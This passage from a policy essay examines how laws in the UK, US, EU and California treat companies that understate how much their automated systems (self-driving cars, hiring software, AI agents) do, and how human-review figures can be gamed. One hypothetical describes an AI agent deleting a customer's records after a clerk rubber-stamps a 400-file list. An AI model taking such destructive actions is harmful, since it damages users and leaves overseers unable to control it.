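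Most of this is not yet in force. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the whole part on authorisation as prospective. The transport secretary cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the government was still consulting on a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), in summer 2026. According to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2025), the government aimed to implement the full framework by the second half of 2027. The offence of using restricted terms had no effect until ministers specified the words (Morgan Lewis, *New restrictions on advertising self driving vehicles in the UK*, 2026), which they did only in July 2026.

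Companies are already changing their language, though not necessarily because of the British rules. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, links Tesla's new European name for Full Self-Driving to its effort to win approval in the EU and the UK.

One part, a permit scheme for passenger services, has applied since May 2026. It covers trials of cars still under development, so Uber's 2016 argument that a safety driver made its cars non-autonomous would fail. But the permit mainly exempts its holder from taxi and bus licensing, so a company with a driver at the wheel could apparently get the ordinary licences instead, much as Tesla runs its Bay Area service under a limousine permit.

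The main objection to state classification is that officials may depend on the company they are judging, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. Criminal penalties for false information help with this, but officials still need enough expertise to notice when a company leaves something out.

### Crash reports at Level 2 and above

Regulators can also impose a duty on products regardless of category. Since 2021, a NHTSA order in the United States has required crash reports for both Level 2 driver assistance, including Tesla's, and automated driving at Level 3 and above.

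The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, so it still covers a system that switches itself off just before impact. A prototype counts as an automated driving system if its maker intends the finished version to be one, even if a safety operator is on board. This definition would lend some support to Smith's argument about Tesla's "aspirational" level. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

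The amendment took effect in June 2025. In Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm describes speculation that the new administration would repeal the order. Instead the agency kept its structure and eased some of the reporting. The category now matters more than it did:

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deploying, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
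| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 only | No report | Monthly report |

Suppose a car turns into a parked van at low speed while its driving software is engaged. A truck tows the car away, but nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys. The maker has to report the crash within five days if it calls the software Level 3, but doesn't have to report it at all if it calls the same software Level 2. Minor crashes are much more common than fatal ones and often have the same causes, so reports of them could show early on that a system is doing more of the driving than its maker says, or driving worse.

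A fair argument for the difference is that Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars, whose makers may never hear of a scraped bumper, while a robotaxi company inspects its own fleet. But the order applies only to crashes that a company has heard about, so carmakers were already not at fault for failing to report the others.

Crash reports depend on how companies label their systems. NHTSA found that companies had reported automated systems as Level 2 and Level 2 systems as automated, and said it was working with them to correct the data. Because the errors went in both directions, they look more like confusion than strategy. Companies can also ask the agency to keep confidential the software version, the crash narrative and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. Outsiders would need the last two to judge whether a label fits.

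Manufacturers object that the crash counts are misleading because the order requires them to report crashes but not miles driven. A company with a million cars that send back data automatically will report more crashes than a rival with few cars and poor records, even if its software is safer. Requiring companies to report monthly mileage with the system engaged would fix much of this problem and reveal how heavily owners rely on the system. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in a 2026 filing the Department of Transportation still describes it as covering both kinds of system.

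### A written reason for an exemption

The EU's AI Act lets developers classify their own systems but requires them to record why. An annex lists uses that normally count as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and developers of high-risk systems must test them, document them and design them for human oversight. Under Article 6(3), a system on the list escapes these duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things:

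- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

A developer that wants to avoid the high-risk duties therefore has a reason to describe its software in these terms. The exception is a system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Ranking job applicants by their likely performance is profiling, so the vendor of software that does this cannot avoid those duties by calling the ranking mere preparation for a recruiter. That claim is easy to make under New York City's hiring law.

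Under Article 6(4), a developer that still considers itself exempt must document its assessment before selling the system, show the document to regulators on request, and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can fine the developer if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk duties. The document should make the developer's knowledge easier to prove, because it records what the company said about its product at a particular time.

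The Act also defines a system's intended purpose partly by the developer's advertising and sales statements. A vendor that tells customers its software "replaces first-round screening" will struggle to convince regulators that it only sorts files.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems while keeping the internal document. Regulators could still have asked for the document, but would have had no list of companies to ask. Parliament and the member states kept registration in the final amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. But the amendment also postponed the high-risk rules for the listed uses, along with the duty to document and register exemptions, until 2 December 2027.

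A vendor could avoid the record by dividing its product. It might sell a program that only extracts qualifications from CVs, which is a narrow procedural task, and leave the customer to rank the candidates in a spreadsheet. If the customer's use turns an exempt system into a high-risk one, the customer can take on the developer's duties under the Act. The customer would then be responsible for software it understands less well than the vendor does, much like the operator in a moral crumple zone.

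Businesses complain that registration burdens companies whose products are harmless. The more serious weakness may be that developers write their own entries, which regulators may rarely read. Journalists, rivals and rejected applicants could at least compare the public entries with the developers' advertisements.

### Withheld evidence and presumed defects

A claimant who suspects that a label is false usually needs the manufacturer's records. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, can help claimants get them. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

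In the Benavides case, Tesla denied having crash data that an outside researcher later recovered. The plaintiffs still had to convince a jury that the car was defective. A European court could have presumed that it was, if the court had ordered Tesla to disclose the data and Tesla had failed to do so.

Two other provisions make it less useful for a manufacturer to blame a human. A manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party, such as an inattentive driver, contributed to the harm. A contract cannot exclude or limit that liability, so terms that make the user of an AI agent responsible would not protect the developer against a claim under the directive. However, a court may reduce the award if the injured person was the careless user.

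The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and lost data. It does not cover a refused loan or a rejected job application, so it would not have helped the woman SCHUFA scored or the drivers Uber deactivated.

The disclosure rule also covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a company that never logged how often users intervened has nothing to withhold. Courts must presume a defect if a product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question, and the directive's preamble extends this to products that lack legally required logging. The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. A developer that classifies its system as exempt therefore avoids both the logging duty and this presumption, unless the claimant can show that the classification was wrong.

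Manufacturers worry that claimants will use disclosure to search for trade secrets or to force settlements of weak claims. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect confidential material. How well this works will depend on national judges, some of whom have little experience of ordering companies to hand over documents.

### California's ban on one excuse

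Since January 2026, the California law AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Lasser-Chere and colleagues worry that companies are making this excuse when they say that an agent "decided" something.

A developer that understates its system argues that the system did not act on its own. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's records after asking a clerk to approve a list of 400 file names. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that nobody is to blame because the agent acted on its own, but the developer may still argue that the agent is only a tool and that the clerk approved the deletion without reading the list. The law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people.

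The legislature could hardly have banned that argument altogether, because it is sometimes true, as it was when Rafaela Vasquez was looking away from the road. But banning one excuse while allowing the other gives defendants a reason to stress how little their systems do. Developers can also still use a milder form of the banned excuse by saying that they could not have foreseen the agent's behaviour. Some lawyers may also think the law is redundant, since a court can't order software to pay damages and would have looked for a person or company anyway.

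A rule to correct understatement would put the burden of proof on the developer. A developer that blamed a supervisor would have to show that the supervisor had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm. In the example, the developer would have to explain how a clerk could have checked 400 file names on one screen.

### Penalties for not investigating

None of these rules does much about a developer that avoids learning what its system can do. Ramakrishnan suggests several remedies for legislatures to consider, all of which would apply after someone successfully sues a developer for causing harm.

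The developer would owe damages beyond compensation if it had not discovered and disclosed the harmful incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also owe them if it had not employed competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate that kind of risk periodically. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for not employing such outsiders. The same penalties could follow if the developer had skipped a specific precaution that a comparable rival used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

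The proposal about rivals' precautions would apply well to OpenAI's missing test for long-range autonomy, if a competitor had a good one and a catastrophe followed. It gives a court a concrete comparison, and the developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know. But it could discourage companies from being the first to adopt a safeguard, since they would raise the standard for themselves and the rest of the industry. Companies might even agree informally not to adopt new safeguards.

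A hypothetical example illustrates how large the extra damages would have to be. A test costs a developer $1 million. If the developer runs the test, finds a problem and sells the product anyway, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit. It would then pay $10 million in compensation and, because its records prove that it knew, $30 million in punitive damages. Its expected cost is $1 million for the test plus a tenth of $40 million, or $5 million. If it does not test, claimants have less evidence, so its chance of losing falls to 5 per cent. It would then pay only the compensation, so its expected cost is $500,000.

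The extra damages would have to be $90 million, nine times the compensation, to make not testing as expensive as testing. If the developer could remove the problem for another $1 million, testing and repairing would cost $2 million in total, and extra damages of $30 million would be enough. A much smaller penalty is therefore enough when a fault is cheap to fix. It still has to be large, because the developer pays it only if the claimant wins, and not investigating makes that less likely.

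Ramakrishnan himself doubts that such penalties would be enough. He also wants the law to give independent parties the power to check, before any harm occurs, that frontier developers are investigating their risks. This would go further than California's SB 53.

Independence would also be hard to achieve. Ramakrishnan points out that many organisations that test frontier models were founded and staffed by former employees of the developers, some of whom probably still own shares in them. The testers also rely on the developers for access to the models. A rule that only required an outside evaluator would let the developer choose a friendly one. The law could instead guarantee evaluators access and have a public body assign them, which would remove most of that choice.

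### Publishing what the human does

Most disputes in the earlier cases were factual ones about how much the human contributed. Companies that claim a person is in charge could help settle them by publishing figures such as how often reviewers overrule the software, how long they spend on each decision, or how many times a driver intervenes per mile. None of the five laws requires companies to publish such figures.

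Interface makes a related proposal for AI agents. It wants developers to log agents' decisions and clearly mark which actions an agent took. It also suggests an insurance scheme in which the insurer compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible. Because its own money would be at stake, the insurer would have good reason to demand the logs and compare them with the developer's description.

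A hypothetical disclosure for a hiring tool shows what such figures can reveal. An employer receives 40,000 applications in a year. The software recommends rejecting or advancing each applicant, and a recruiter confirms or reverses each recommendation.

| Measure | Recommended rejections | Recommended advances |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 34,000 | 6,000 |
| Recommendations reversed by a recruiter | 340 (1%) | 600 (10%) |
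| Average time per decision | 4 seconds | 3 minutes |
| CVs opened by a recruiter | 2,040 (6%) | 6,000 (100%) |

The recruiters clearly review the applicants whom the software likes, but their role in rejections looks nominal, because nobody can assess a career in four seconds. If all 340 reversals came from the 2,040 CVs that recruiters opened, they disagreed with the software on one in six of those, so the low overall reversal rate for rejections may not mean that the software is excellent. The one-in-six rate may not hold for the other 31,960 rejected applicants, since recruiters probably opened the CVs that seemed most promising, but it is a good reason to check those rejections.

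The employer could make the same year's figures look much better without changing its practice. It could pool the two columns and report an average of about 30 seconds per decision, which sounds like a quick but real review. It could also announce that recruiters overrule the software "in up to 10 per cent of cases", although the 10 per cent rate applies only to applicants the software recommended.

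With small changes to the process, the employer could improve the figures themselves:

- It could lower the software's pass mark so that it advances 10,000 applicants instead of 6,000. If recruiters then reject nearly all of the extra 4,000, the overall reversal rate rises from about 2 per cent to about 12 per cent, though nobody has read any more of the CVs that the software rejects.
- It could keep each file on the screen for at least 30 seconds before the recruiter can click. The average time rises, and the recruiter can look at something else while waiting.
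- It could tell recruiters to reverse a fixed share of rejections. They would probably swap applicants near the borderline, where the choice matters least.

Publishing figures for each type of decision separately would stop the pooling, and showing the spread of times instead of an average would expose the artificial delay. A blind review would be harder to game. An outside auditor would pick 200 rejected applicants at random and have recruiters judge them without seeing the software's recommendation. If the recruiters would advance 24 of the applicants (12 per cent), compared with 1 per cent in ordinary work, the recommendation is evidently influencing their decisions. Some of the gap would come from ordinary disagreement between recruiters, which the auditor could estimate by giving the same files to two of them.

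In cars, fewer interventions per mile may mean that the software has improved, that drivers have stopped watching, or that the company counted only miles on easy roads. To tell these apart, regulators would need crash rates and data from the camera that watches the driver. For AI agents, the useful numbers would be the steps taken between approvals and the share of requests that users refuse. But a developer could inflate the number of approvals by asking about trivial actions, and users who face dozens of prompts an hour might soon approve everything.

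Companies will object that these records are expensive and reveal how their products work, though the cost is probably small because software that presents a recommendation can also record what happens next. A stronger objection is that the records also put reviewers under surveillance. An employer facing a lawsuit could use the four-second average to blame the recruiter for carelessness, and the disclosure would then have helped make the recruiter a crumple zone.

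The employer should therefore also have to publish how many hours it gave the reviewers. Spending three minutes on each of the 34,000 rejections would take 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one full-time recruiter. Spending four seconds on each would take 38 hours, about a week's work. If the employer allowed only a week, the recruiter who clicked through the list did what the employer had planned.
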